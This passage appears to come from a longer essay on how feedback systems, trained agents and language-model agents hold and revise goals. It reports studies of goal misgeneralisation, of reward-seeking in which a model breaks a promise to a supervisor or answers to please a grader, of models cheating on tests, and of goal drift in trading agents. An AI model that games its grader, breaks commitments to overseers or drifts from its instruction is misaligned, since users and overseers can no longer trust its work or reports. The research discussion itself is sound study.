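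It holds up much better for the criterion. Suppose the arm has learned all it can about every object on the table. Its progress is then 0 for all of them, so it picks objects at random, and it has no other measure that could rank fetching a toy above waving a stick. An agent with several conflicting needs, as in Muraven's model, would at least have more than one reason to prefer a goal. The arm can switch from the stick to the toy when its progress with the stick slows, but it can't give up progress for something else, as a person does when they keep visiting a sick friend for years without getting any better at it.

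## Trained neural agents: the reward, the instruction and the goal pursued

The practising robot arm preferred some goals to others because its designers had written learning progress into its program. Nobody writes a preference like this into a large neural network. The designers choose a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the network until the reward is high. People then use the trained agent, and its instructions often come from someone who had no part in training it.

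A thermostat's temperature setting is what the owner asks for, what the circuit uses to compute its error, and roughly what the room reaches. In a trained agent, three separate things fill these roles: the instruction the agent receives, the reward that shaped the network, and the goal its behaviour serves. Here, calling something the pursued goal means only that it predicts what the agent will do when circumstances change. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses "motivation" in the same limited sense, to describe a system's inputs and outputs without assuming that any part inside it is structured like a motive.

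### What a reward does to a network

Take a very simple agent that looks for a coin by moving left or right. It receives two signals. The first, c, is +1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. The second, b, is always 2, and stands for whatever looks the same on every level of the game. The agent moves right with probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·c + v·b))

The weights w and v start at 0, so at first the agent moves at random. When it moves right and receives a reward r, a standard "policy-gradient" method changes the weights as follows, where α is a small fixed number:

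change in w = α·r·(1 − p)·c

change in v = α·r·(1 − p)·b

Suppose the coin is on the right in every training level. Both weights then rise, and v rises twice as fast because its signal is twice as strong. By the time w is 0.8 and v is 1.6, the agent moves right 98 per cent of the time and nearly always gets the coin. If somebody now puts the coin on the left, w·c becomes −0.8, v·b is still 3.2, and the agent moves right, away from the coin, 92 per cent of the time. Other weights would have produced the same behaviour in training:

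| w·c with the coin on the right | v·b | Moves right, coin on the right | Moves right, coin on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 98% | 2% |
| 2 | 2 | 98% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 98% | 92% |

All three agents earn the same reward in training, so the reward gives no advantage to the one that looks for coins. The outcome of training depends on which signal the network learns more easily.

The reward r appears in the rule for changing the weights but not in the formula for choosing a move. After training, the agent would therefore behave the same with the reward disconnected, whereas a thermostat cannot work without its dial.

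### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a real network could go wrong in this way. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent became good at the game by training on 100,000 different levels, and was then tested on levels with the coin in a random place. It usually ran to the right-hand end and ignored the coin.

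In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what its reward measured. An agent that fell into the first pit would score just as badly, but because its skills had failed rather than its goal.

Counting the coins an agent gets can hide the problem, because the coin often lies on the way. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the altered levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The difference of under four points could simply come from the agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

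When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. The simple agent's learning rule may explain why so few levels can matter. If the coin is on the left and the agent happens to move left, the reward raises w and lowers v by an amount proportional to p instead of 1 − p. On such a level p is 0.92, while on an ordinary level 1 − p is 0.02, so the change is about fifty times as large as the change from another ordinary success. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough variety, even though every coin still lay to the right of the starting point.

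This remedy was less effective in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they scattered the cheese over larger regions around the corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite big. In another maze, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. That is hard to call a mistake, because nothing in its training had shown whether colour or shape mattered.

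The agent can also learn to pursue a means as an end. In a third game, it needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. It trained with many chests and few keys. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

Like the pole balancer, these agents had a critic, which estimates future reward, and a separate policy, which chooses actions. The CoinRun critic gave high values to being at the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the place to which its critic gave the highest value. Neither part had learned to get the coin. The critic had learned something like "be at the wall" and the policy something like "go right", so it would be misleading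 to speak of one goal stored in the network.

### Do trained agents seek reward?

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued from how this kind of training works that it will not generally produce a "reward optimizer". He uses the term for an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward.

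Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press makes the network more likely to repeat the computations that came just before it, which were probably about rubbish. The robot might later discover that the button delivers the reward. In Turner's view, this gives it no reason to press the button, because no reward has yet strengthened any tendency to seek button presses.

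Turner argues that selecting the agents with the highest reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the rewarded object is the only red thing in the room, the same training favours agents that seek red things. He adds that natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet most people want food, friends and love more than they want as many children as possible. The CoinRun agent fits his argument well, since it pursued neither the reward nor the coin.

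On the usual view, reward has two roles, which the philosopher de Font Reaulx describes as opposing demands in theories of natural agents. Reward must be simple enough to be an innate signal for learning, and it must also be something of basic value that the agent is trying to achieve. Turner treats reward as a signal for learning but not as something the agent is trying to achieve.

The writer Gwern Branwen disagreed. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, he held that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target. A simple training rule can produce a complicated agent, including one that works out what will earn reward and then does it. This argument is strongest for language models. The CoinRun network had no way to learn that rewards exist, but a language model is trained on text about rewards and graders before its reinforcement learning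 begins, so it may already reason about them, and reinforcement learning can strengthen that reasoning. It also trains on a great variety of tasks, and a habit of working out what the grader will reward is useful in all of them, whereas a habit of seeking coins helps only where there are coins. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary reasoning about means.

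Turner has since accepted that he overlooked what language models know before this stage of training, though he still doubts that ordinary training will turn them into reward optimizers. The argument shows that a reward-seeking model is possible, and perhaps likely, but we need an experiment to find out whether a particular model seeks reward.

### Moving the grader instead of the coin

Langosco and colleagues could move the coin away from the end of the level. It is harder to separate what a grader rewards from what developers want, because a capable model may notice that it is being tested and adjust its behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to avoid this problem by changing what the model believes. They took copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved during its training at a stage with no safety training,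 and trained two versions of each copy on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swaps what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants.

In the main test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can't complete its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke its promise:

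| Copy of the model | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy's belief about the grader best predicts its choice. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually gave up the task, even though the leadership in that condition wanted the task finished. It was therefore neither simply determined to finish its work nor following the leadership.

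Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of coding style, such as between two ways to write a loop. Across 14 evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader generally grew during training. Their preferences between the other authorities changed much less, so they had not just become more suggestible. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of a different model to favour the user, the grader or the leadership. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the method correctly identified which authority each version favoured on short programming tasks.

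In one transcript, which the researchers picked because it is striking, the instruction and the reward conflict. A user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicates that a grader rewards even numbers. The model reasons that it should please the grader and answers 4.

The study is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model more responsive to what it thinks will be rewarded. But the honesty result compares only two stages of one training run, and safety training might change it. The growth on coding tasks also varied between evaluations. The method doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other aim, and it doesn't test whether the model would tamper with the reward itself. Turner's narrower claim about reward optimizers may therefore still be true, but if he is read as saying that trained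 agents ignore reward, this model is a counterexample. Højmark and colleagues note that saved copies from the training of several other leading models also reason about what a grader wants without special prompting. This reasoning often doesn't closely match what the model then does.

A model that cheats on a test is not necessarily seeking reward, because it may have learned a habit of skipping difficult software tests without any reasoning about rewards. Still, a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat was much more responsive to the grader than the ordinary version, with an average gap in the grader's favour of 86 points compared with 33.

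### An instruction as a reference value

A language-model agent usually works in a loop. Its context, the text that the model reads before each step, starts with an instruction. The model writes a command, a program carries it out, the result goes into the context, and the model writes the next command. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, argue that cybernetics could supply the theory that such agents lack. In their notation, c is the context, a the action and o the observation that comes back:

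c(t+1) = f(c(t), a(t), o(t))

The context is the state of the system, the model is the regulator, and the observations are the feedback. It is natural to add that the instruction is the reference value. For an agent asked to repair a program, the comparison with the heated room looks like this:

| Part of the loop | Heated room | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reference value | Dial setting | Instruction in the context |
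| Measurement | Thermometer reading | Test results and error messages |
| Comparison | A circuit subtracts one from the other | The model reads both and judges |
| Action on the error | Heater | The model writes new code |

The comparison helps explain some common failures. Wang and colleagues describe "feedback blindness", in which an agent is told that a test failed and then produces much the same plan again. The measurement reaches the agent but doesn't affect its action, so the loop is open at that point. They suggest a program that rejects any new edit until the agent writes down which test failed and why.

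The comparison with a heated room fits the third row less well. The thermostat's circuit is separate from its heater, so a weak heater has no effect on the subtraction. In the agent, the model that wrote the code also checks whether the code meets the instruction, so a misunderstanding that caused a bad edit may also lead the model to approve that edit. Software tests reduce this problem because they pass or fail regardless of the model's judgment. But the agent controls the test results, just as the heated room controlled the thermometer's reading. The agent can therefore make a test pass without doing what the user wanted.

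The reference value causes a deeper problem, because the model's interpretation of it can change during a task. A thermostat dial set to 20 stays at 20, but a model has to interpret its instruction afresh at each step. An instruction to "tidy up the payment code without changing what it does" remains in the context, but after several hundred steps it may be a few lines among many pages of error messages. The model may gradually come to treat "without changing what it does" as "without breaking the tests", and so pursue a different result even though the instruction's wording hasn't changed.

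Agents also write their own subgoals. An agent told to repair a login page may write "find where the session expires" and work on that for an hour. This resembles Powers's hierarchy, in which a higher loop sets the reference value of a lower one. In Powers's model, though, the higher loop is separate and keeps acting on the lower one. In an agent, the instruction and the more recent subgoal are both text in the same context, so the instruction keeps priority only if the model interprets them that way.

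Wang and colleagues propose two remedies. Every 20 to 50 steps, the agent should receive the original specification again, with lists of what is done, what remains and what is failing. If the list of failures doesn't shrink over several checks, a slower outer loop should reformulate the goal or ask a person. They trace this arrangement to Ashby, but the slow loop in his homeostat changed the wiring and left the limits alone. An outer loop that rewrites the goal because the agent keeps missing it is close to a thermostat that turns its own dial to match the room's temperature. Asking a person avoids this problem because the person can judge the new goal by something other than the agent's failure to reach the old one.

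An agent with several standing instructions must decide which one matters now. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) imagines a personal assistant that receives a critical warning from work, a burst of family messages and a health alert within a few minutes. Ferreira argues that feedback can regulate the assistant's behaviour once a target is active, but doesn't explain which target should become active or whether the assistant should act at all.

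### Goal drift in a simulated fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how well language-model agents keep following an instruction. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund. Its first instruction, called the system prompt, was either to make as much profit as possible or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 rounds of trading, it received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal but did not order it to switch. The drift score compares its purchases with those of an agent under no pressure. If the unpressured agent puts 80 per cent of its budget into shares that suit the first instruction and the pressured agent puts in 60 per cent, the score is 0.2.

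With a plain system prompt, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when their goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was reducing emissions. A more forceful prompt, which called the goal their "one and only goal", cut these scores sharply. In a harder version of the task, the agents had to pursue profit temporarily, as a means to cutting emissions later, and switch back when the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds, though it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held.

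Length alone doesn't seem to cause the drift. When the researchers replaced the profit-seeking rounds with an equally long stretch of one repeated word, most drift scores were much lower. When they instead replaced the agents' past replies with meaningless sentences, the scores rose with the number of them. They conclude that agents tend to continue the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, but they consider the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The second test is also weak because an agent that copies the meaningless sentences can't place any orders, so it gets the maximum drift score without having adopted another goal. In Langosco and colleagues' terms, its skills may have failed instead.

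*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, tested newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, under the same kind of pressure. With a forceful prompt, all of them showed essentially no drift in 30 rounds. The researchers then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, mostly continued to drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

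Some of the other models seemed to identify the right goal but didn't fully act on it. After the instructed goal changed, they put new money into shares that fit the new goal but kept inherited shares that didn't. It's debatable whether this counts as goal drift. The forceful prompt did require them to use the whole budget, including existing shares, but when Menon and colleagues left that sentence out, GPT-5-mini also had trouble. So some of the apparent drift may be uncertainty about what the instruction means.

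All the models in the main takeover test continued from the same run by GPT-4o mini, so the test shows how they respond to one bad example, not how often agents inherit drift in general. Most of them recovered in a second setting, a hospital emergency room, but the instruction there was to treat insured patients first, while the pressure was to treat the sickest first. An agent that treats the sickest first has drifted by the researchers' measure, but many people would prefer it to one that follows the instruction.

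The models are not trained during any of these tests, so their weights are fixed and the reward that shaped them no longer applies. The instruction stays in the context, but their behaviour can still come to serve a different goal because the rest of the text has changed.

### Could one ranking explain the choices?

If a model had stable preferences of its own, a single ranking of outcomes (a utility function) might predict its behavior under many different instructions. The natural test is to offer the model pairs of outcomes and check whether its choices fit one ranking, without cycles such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

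Consistent choices are stronger evidence of a regularity when the test includes more outcomes. A model choosing at random between pairs would rank three outcomes consistently 75 per cent of the time, five outcomes about 12 per cent of the time, and ten only about once in ten million. But the regularity need not be a preference about outcomes. If the tester lists each pair in alphabetical order, a model that always picks the first option will produce a perfectly consistent ranking. The tester has to swap the order and vary the wording to rule this out.

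The trading experiments vary more than the wording, and at least one model shows no fixed ranking of profit and emissions. Menon and colleagues had the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 pursue profit for 15 rounds, then changed the goal in its system prompt to low emissions, but it kept pursuing profit. In a separate test, it was given profit as the goal in its system prompt and low emissions in a user's message, and it chose low emissions. These choices don't fit a rule of always obeying the system prompt either, because the model went against that prompt both times.

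The Gemini models are harder to interpret because they adopted the goal of low emissions both when the system prompt changed and when the user asked them to. Menon and colleagues suggest that in the second case the models deliberately put the user first. A mild preference for low emissions would also explain the behaviour, and would be consistent with Arike and colleagues' finding that older models drifted further towards low emissions than towards profit. But Arike and colleagues point out that their messages for the two goals may not have been equally persuasive. Menon and colleagues changed the system prompt only from profit to emissions. Running the same test in reverse would help to distinguish a preference about emissions from a tendency to follow whoever gave the instruction.

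A utility function can predict behaviour only if its ranking of options stays the same when the instructions and wording change. A function that depends on the whole context, including who asked for what and in which words, could fit any behaviour, even that of a model that always picks the first option.

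## What the loops share, and where the top standard comes from

Each of the seven cases has a standard, something that compares results with it, and something that acts on that comparison. The cases differ in how much of themselves they can change. In the table below, the top standard is the criterion for which of a system's other goals are kept, and no loop inside the system changes it.

| Case | Where the standard is | What measures error | What acts | What the system can revise | By what criterion | Who or what fixed the top standard |
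|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torpedo | Sensor and steering circuits | The same circuits | Rudder | Only its course | None | Engineers |
| Homeostat | Central position and 45-degree limit | Angle of the magnet | Coils, then switches | Its connections | Magnet back within the limit | Ashby |
| Person, in Powers's theory | Reference values at every level | A comparison at every level | Lower loops, then muscles | Lower goals, and perhaps the highest learned ones | The goal above, or bodily errors | Genes |
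| Pole balancer | Rule that scores a fall as −1 | Critic's prediction error | Pushes on the cart | Policy and value function | Expected reward | Designers |
| Agent with bodily needs | Set points | Drive | Learned actions, such as eating | Policy and value function | Fall in drive | Researchers, or evolution in a real animal |
| Practising robot arm | Target for each attempt | Distance from the target | Arm and gripper | Targets and stored movements | Learning progress | Designers |
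| Language-model agent | Instruction, as the model interprets it | The model and any software tests | Commands the model writes | Plans and subgoals | The instruction again | User and developers |

### Four different achievements

A torpedo corrects an action when it turns its rudder. The homeostat changes its way of acting when its switches step, and so does the pole balancer when it learns a better push. The late driver chooses a subgoal when she raises her target speed to 72 kilometres an hour. Replacing a standard differs from these changes because the system then judges its results by something new.

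A system can do one of these without the others. The practising arm picks a new target for every attempt but can't correct a movement once it has begun. The homeostat finds new ways of acting but has no subgoals.

A new subgoal can look like a new standard because both give the system a new reference value. One way to tell them apart is to remove whatever the new goal was for. If the clinic cancels the appointment, the driver's target of 72 should disappear too. The game-playing agent that learned to collect keys kept collecting them when it already had enough for every chest, so keys had become something like a standard for it. But training produced this by accident, and no part of the agent had judged keys worth having by comparing them with anything else.

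Reorganization, in Powers's theory, is the clearest proposal for how a system could replace a standard for a reason, but he simulated it only for learning skills.

### The regress argument

There is a general argument that no system could revise all its standards for reasons of its own:

1. To revise a goal for a reason, a system has to judge the goal by some other criterion.
2. Either that criterion stays fixed or the system revises it too.
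3. If the system revises it for a reason, it needs a further criterion.
4. A finite system has a limited number of criteria, and none of them appears twice in the chain.
5. So the chain ends in a criterion that the system does not revise for a reason.

The first premise relies on the example of the thermostat that sets its own dial, which shows that you can't judge whether a goal is good by measuring how far the system is from meeting it.

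A system could still have several top standards that conflict, because different chains may end in different criteria. The last criterion in a chain can also change. The speed of Jenkin's governor changed when its surfaces wore down, though nothing in the governor had judged the new speed to be better.

In most of the seven cases, the chain is very short and ends in something a designer chose. It is longest in Powers's theory, where it runs from the pedal to speed, to arrival, to keeping a promise, and finally to the kind of person the driver wants to be. Reorganization can revise that last goal, but the bodily reference values that drive reorganization are inherited. Muraven's model has no goals at the top, but its chain also ends in innate needs, which are at the bottom.

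The language-model agent is harder to place. Somebody can ask it whether its instruction is sensible, and it can write a criticism, then a criticism of that. What it accepts as a good criticism depends on its context and on its weights, which stay fixed during the task. Presumably the chain ends there, but nobody can point to the last criterion in the network, and it may vary from one conversation to the next. (Goal drift is no counterexample, because an agent that drifts has not revised its goal for a reason.)

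### Selection and circles

Random change does not avoid the conclusion. A standard can change at random without a criterion to guide it, but something still has to determine which changes last. If that happens inside the system, as in reorganization, whatever selects the changes is itself a standard, and the argument applies to it too. If it happens between systems, as when evolution shapes an animal's set points, no animal has revised anything for a reason. Selection does explain how a top standard can arise without a designer.

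A circle is a better objection, because it denies the fourth premise. Someone might have one target for monthly earnings and another for monthly spending, and each month move each target a quarter of the way towards the other. If she starts with 2,000 for earnings and 3,000 for spending, both settle at 2,500. Both targets are open to revision, and she revises each because of the other.

But if she starts with 4,000 and 5,000, both settle at 4,500. The circle brings her targets into agreement without favouring any level, so the result depends on where she began. It also depends on the rule that moves each target a quarter of the way. If she disliked overtime, and her earnings target therefore moved less than her spending target, the result would be lower, and her dislike would be a third criterion from outside the circle.

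A rule for revising standards is not itself a standard, so a system could, strictly speaking, have no top standard. Its goals would still depend on a starting point and a revision rule, neither of which it had chosen for a reason. It could revise that rule too, but only by using another rule.

### Does keeping a goal take a model of the world?

Wherever its standard comes from, a system also needs a way to meet it, and cyberneticians have long argued that this requires a model of whatever the system regulates. The best-known version of this claim is a theorem in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). In their set-up, the events in a system, S, and the actions of a regulator, R, together determine an outcome, Z. A regulator is optimal if it minimises the entropy of the outcomes, −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero when the outcome is always the same. The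 theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator takes one definite action for each event, so a mapping h: S → R relates the system's events to the regulator's actions.

Take a room whose temperature depends on the weather and on what the regulator does:

| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold day | 20 | 5 | −10 |
| Warm day | 35 | 20 | 5 |

Heating on cold days and doing nothing on warm ones always gives 20 degrees, so the entropy is zero. The proof concerns a regulator that sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same weather. If the two actions lead to different outcomes, shifting the odds between them could make the outcomes less varied, so the regulator is not optimal. If they lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop one of them without changing the outcome.

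The paper's title claims much more than this. A regulator that tosses a coin on cold days to choose between a gas heater and an equally strong electric one is just as successful, but the weather does not determine its action. Conant and Ashby accept that such regulators are optimal without being models, and call them unnecessarily complex. The mapping can also be trivial. If a cellar stays at 12 degrees whatever the weather, "always do nothing" is an optimal rule and counts as a model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects to the theorem on this ground, since a policy that never varies is no evidence that an agent has modelled anything. In his post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth says the paper has perhaps "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen on a mathematics paper.

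The theorem also ignores what the regulator is for. Doing nothing on cold days and cooling on warm ones always gives 5 degrees, which has zero entropy too. (Conant and Ashby set such ties aside to simplify the proof.)

Later versions change some assumptions. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* allows the outcome to depend partly on chance. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) describes good regulation as a one-to-one mapping between regulator and system. That is stronger than the 1970 result, in which h may assign the same action to many events.

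### A valve that models the weather

Conant and Ashby called error correction a primitive way to regulate, because an error has to occur before it can be corrected. They described a cow whose brain makes it generate heat when its blood cools. But if icy air blows past, nerves in the cow's skin detect the cold, and its blood warms up without cooling first.

Error correction can nevertheless remove a disturbance completely if the disturbance follows a simple rule. According to the internal model principle, which the control theorists Francis and Wonham set out in 1976, a controller that does this contains a model of the process that produces the disturbance. The slowly moving valve in the heated room is an example. Let d be the outside temperature, u the heat supplied, e the error, and k a fixed number. In steady weather:

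d(t+1) = d(t)

u(t+1) = u(t) + k·e(t)

Once the error is zero, the second line becomes u(t+1) = u(t), so the valve stays as it is, by the same rule as the weather.

If the outside temperature instead falls by one degree an hour, the rule no longer matches the change outside. With k at one half and hourly adjustments, a room that responds at once stays 2 degrees too cold for as long as the fall continues. A valve could remove this error if it also stored its rate of opening and kept opening at that rate when the error was zero. It would then contain a model of steady change.

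*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind a general version of the principle. The environment must run independently of the controller, and the controller must eventually bring the system to its target from any starting point and keep it there. Once the system is on target, the controller must run without using its measurements. The valve meets this condition, but a controller in a noisy room may have to keep reacting to stay within its margin. Each state of the environment must also correspond to exactly one state of the whole system. Baltieri and colleagues find this last assumption hard to justify. Without it, they can show only that the controller models the environment, the regulated system and itself taken together.

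*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) needs fewer assumptions because its requirements are weaker. It covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. An observer chooses a "good set", the combinations of agent and environment states that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains at least one group of combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they enter it. For each state of the agent, the observer can list the environment states that occur with it in that group and treat the list as the agent's belief. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently with the agent's actions and sensor readings.

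Every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model, but the model may be trivial. A doorstop, for example, has only one state, so it can be interpreted as having only one belief, that the door is somewhere it will stay open. That belief never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with each clue.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

The result by Richens and colleagues concerns agents that accept a wide range of goals. They assume a world with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, whose probabilities never change and whose state the agent can fully observe. The agent follows a fixed rule without randomness. For every goal made of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with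 an error of at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 30 per cent of the time. The robot must choose between two goals for its next ten pushes, opening the door at most k times or more than k times, and its first move commits it to one of them. The chance of at most two openings is 38 per cent, and of at most three, 65 per cent. The best agent therefore switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 3, and from that switch we can estimate that a push works about 3 times in 10.

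For this door, the bound is about 0.065 if the agent is perfect at goals of 100 steps. The bound is the same for an agent that reaches only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of 1,000 steps. Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random world with 20 states. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error.

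Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues goals only for the next step need not contain any such information. Their main theorem shows that the information is present in the agent's choices, but it doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, if δ is below one half, and to worlds that agents can't fully observe. It also shows that, for agents that don't randomise, simpler goals are enough, each a choice between only two sequences of steps. But the goals must concern the true state of the world. If they concern only what the agent observes, the agent may succeed without knowing what lies behind its observations. The heated room is a modest example, since the loop can still hold the thermometer at its setting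 when there is a lamp underneath it.

Simple loops can therefore keep a goal with a trivial or very small model, while an agent that can reach many distant goals needs much more information about its world. This information doesn't supply a top standard. Conant and Ashby choose the measure of success, Virgo and colleagues let an observer choose the good set, and Richens and colleagues give the agent its goals as inputs. A robot that knows exactly how often the door opens can try for "at most three times" or "more than three times", but that knowledge gives it no reason to pursue either goal.

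## Does a loop have goals of its own? Need, self-maintenance and history

The robot at the sticky door gets its goals from somebody else. Critics of cybernetics have long made a similar complaint about the torpedo, which steers towards the ship although only the navy wants the ship sunk. A goal of the torpedo's own would have to belong to it and not only to its designer, its user or an observer. Philosophers and biologists have tried to explain how a system could have such a goal by looking at what the system needs, how it maintains itself, and how its behaviour arose.

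### The pilot who can walk away

Hans Jonas attacked the 1943 paper in *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953). He argued that its definition of purpose confuses "serving a purpose" with "having purpose". A hammer serves a purpose, and so does a torpedo, however well it steers. His argument imagines a torpedo with a man inside, and runs roughly like this:

1. A torpedo with a human pilot chases a ship just as a self-steering one does.
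2. The pilot has the purpose. He can climb out and walk away, and he takes the purpose with him.
3. Engineers replace him with a sensor and a steering circuit, neither of which wants to hit anything.
4. No part of the new torpedo has a purpose, so the whole torpedo has none.

The last step assumes that a whole can have a purpose only if one of its parts has it. By that reasoning, a thirsty person wouldn't want water, because no single brain cell wants it and removing any one cell wouldn't remove the thirst. The argument does establish the weaker claim that the behaviour of a whole doesn't show where the purpose is, since the piloted torpedo behaves like a purposeful thing although its purpose sits in one detachable part.

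Jonas could answer that brain cells, unlike steering circuits, are alive. *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, develops the related idea that complex desires about the world must be built out of simpler ones, and suggests that the Go-playing program AlphaGo lacks this structure and has no "skin in the game". This might explain how a brain can have purposes, but its cells are made of molecules, which have none. At some level a purpose has to arise from parts without purposes, and Jonas still has to explain why this can happen in a cell but not in a torpedo.

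In *AI Wellbeing*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask whether existing AI systems have mental states. One of their conditions, which the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* call the "reality requirement", is that a thing has no mental states of its own if somebody else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. A marionette fails this condition because the puppeteer intends each movement, and the piloted torpedo fails for the same reason. The self-steering torpedo passes because no engineer has a belief or desire about the particular turn it makes when the ship swerves. Passing removes one reason to deny that the torpedo has a purpose, but it doesn't give us a reason to think it has one.

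Jonas also claimed that the 1943 definition would make death the goal of life, because it ties purpose to a final condition and every life ends in death. This is a fair objection to the wide definition, especially after Rosenblueth and Wiener extended it to compass needles, but it fails when purpose is defined by negative feedback. When a drought brings an antelope closer to death, the antelope walks farther to find water. If death were its reference value, the drought would be reducing its error, and the antelope would have no reason to move.

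### Creatures of need

Jonas's positive thesis was that only beings with needs have goals:

1. A machine exists whether or not it is running. A torpedo on a rack is still a torpedo.
2. A living thing exists only as long as it keeps exchanging matter with its surroundings and renewing its own body.
3. It therefore needs things, and can lose its existence if it fails to get them.
4. Only something with a stake of this kind can have a purpose.

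The second premise has to be weakened slightly. Tardigrades, tiny animals that live in moss and water, can dry out and almost stop their metabolism for years, then revive. But a dried tardigrade can't feed, grow or move until it gets water, so Jonas can still say that a living thing has to renew itself sooner or later. A car doesn't refute the third premise either. It needs petrol to run but not to remain a car, and its owner, not the car, is worse off when the petrol runs out.

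The fourth premise is much less secure. People want plenty of things that serve no bodily need, such as to finish a crossword, so bodily need can't determine what every goal is about. Jonas can reply that needs make it possible to have goals at all, whatever the goals are about. But suppose doctors make a novelist indestructible halfway through writing a book, so that she no longer needs food or air. It would be very odd to conclude that she stopped wanting to finish the book the moment the treatment worked. If Jonas replies that her wants are left over from a life of need, he is explaining them by her history rather than her present needs.

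### Systems that make themselves

Jonas's idea influenced biologists and philosophers who turned it into conditions one can check. In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as "autopoietic", or self-producing. In a cell, enzymes build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting apart, so each helps produce the conditions the other needs. Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio later made this mutual dependence the centre of a theory of biological autonomy.

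*Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) names three conditions for agency that Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set out in 2009:

- Individuality: the system's own activity marks it off from its surroundings and keeps it in being.
- Normativity: the system regulates what it does by a standard, and that standard comes from what it must do to continue.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system itself adjusts its exchanges with its surroundings, instead of only being pushed about by them.

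If a system meets these conditions, its standard follows from what the system is. Nobody had to decide that running out of sugar is bad for a bacterium. The argument also needs the premise that a standard with this source is the system's own.

A self-producing system also needs regulation to have goals of its own. A candle flame helps to keep itself burning by melting the wax that feeds it, but it does nothing different when the wax runs low. Di Paolo argued in 2005 that a self-producing system also has to detect when it is drifting towards its limits and act before it reaches them. This requires a gap between a warning limit and a fatal one, as Ashby's essential variables do.

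Three cases show how demanding the conditions are:

| Case | What its activity produces | What happens if regulation fails | Why that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
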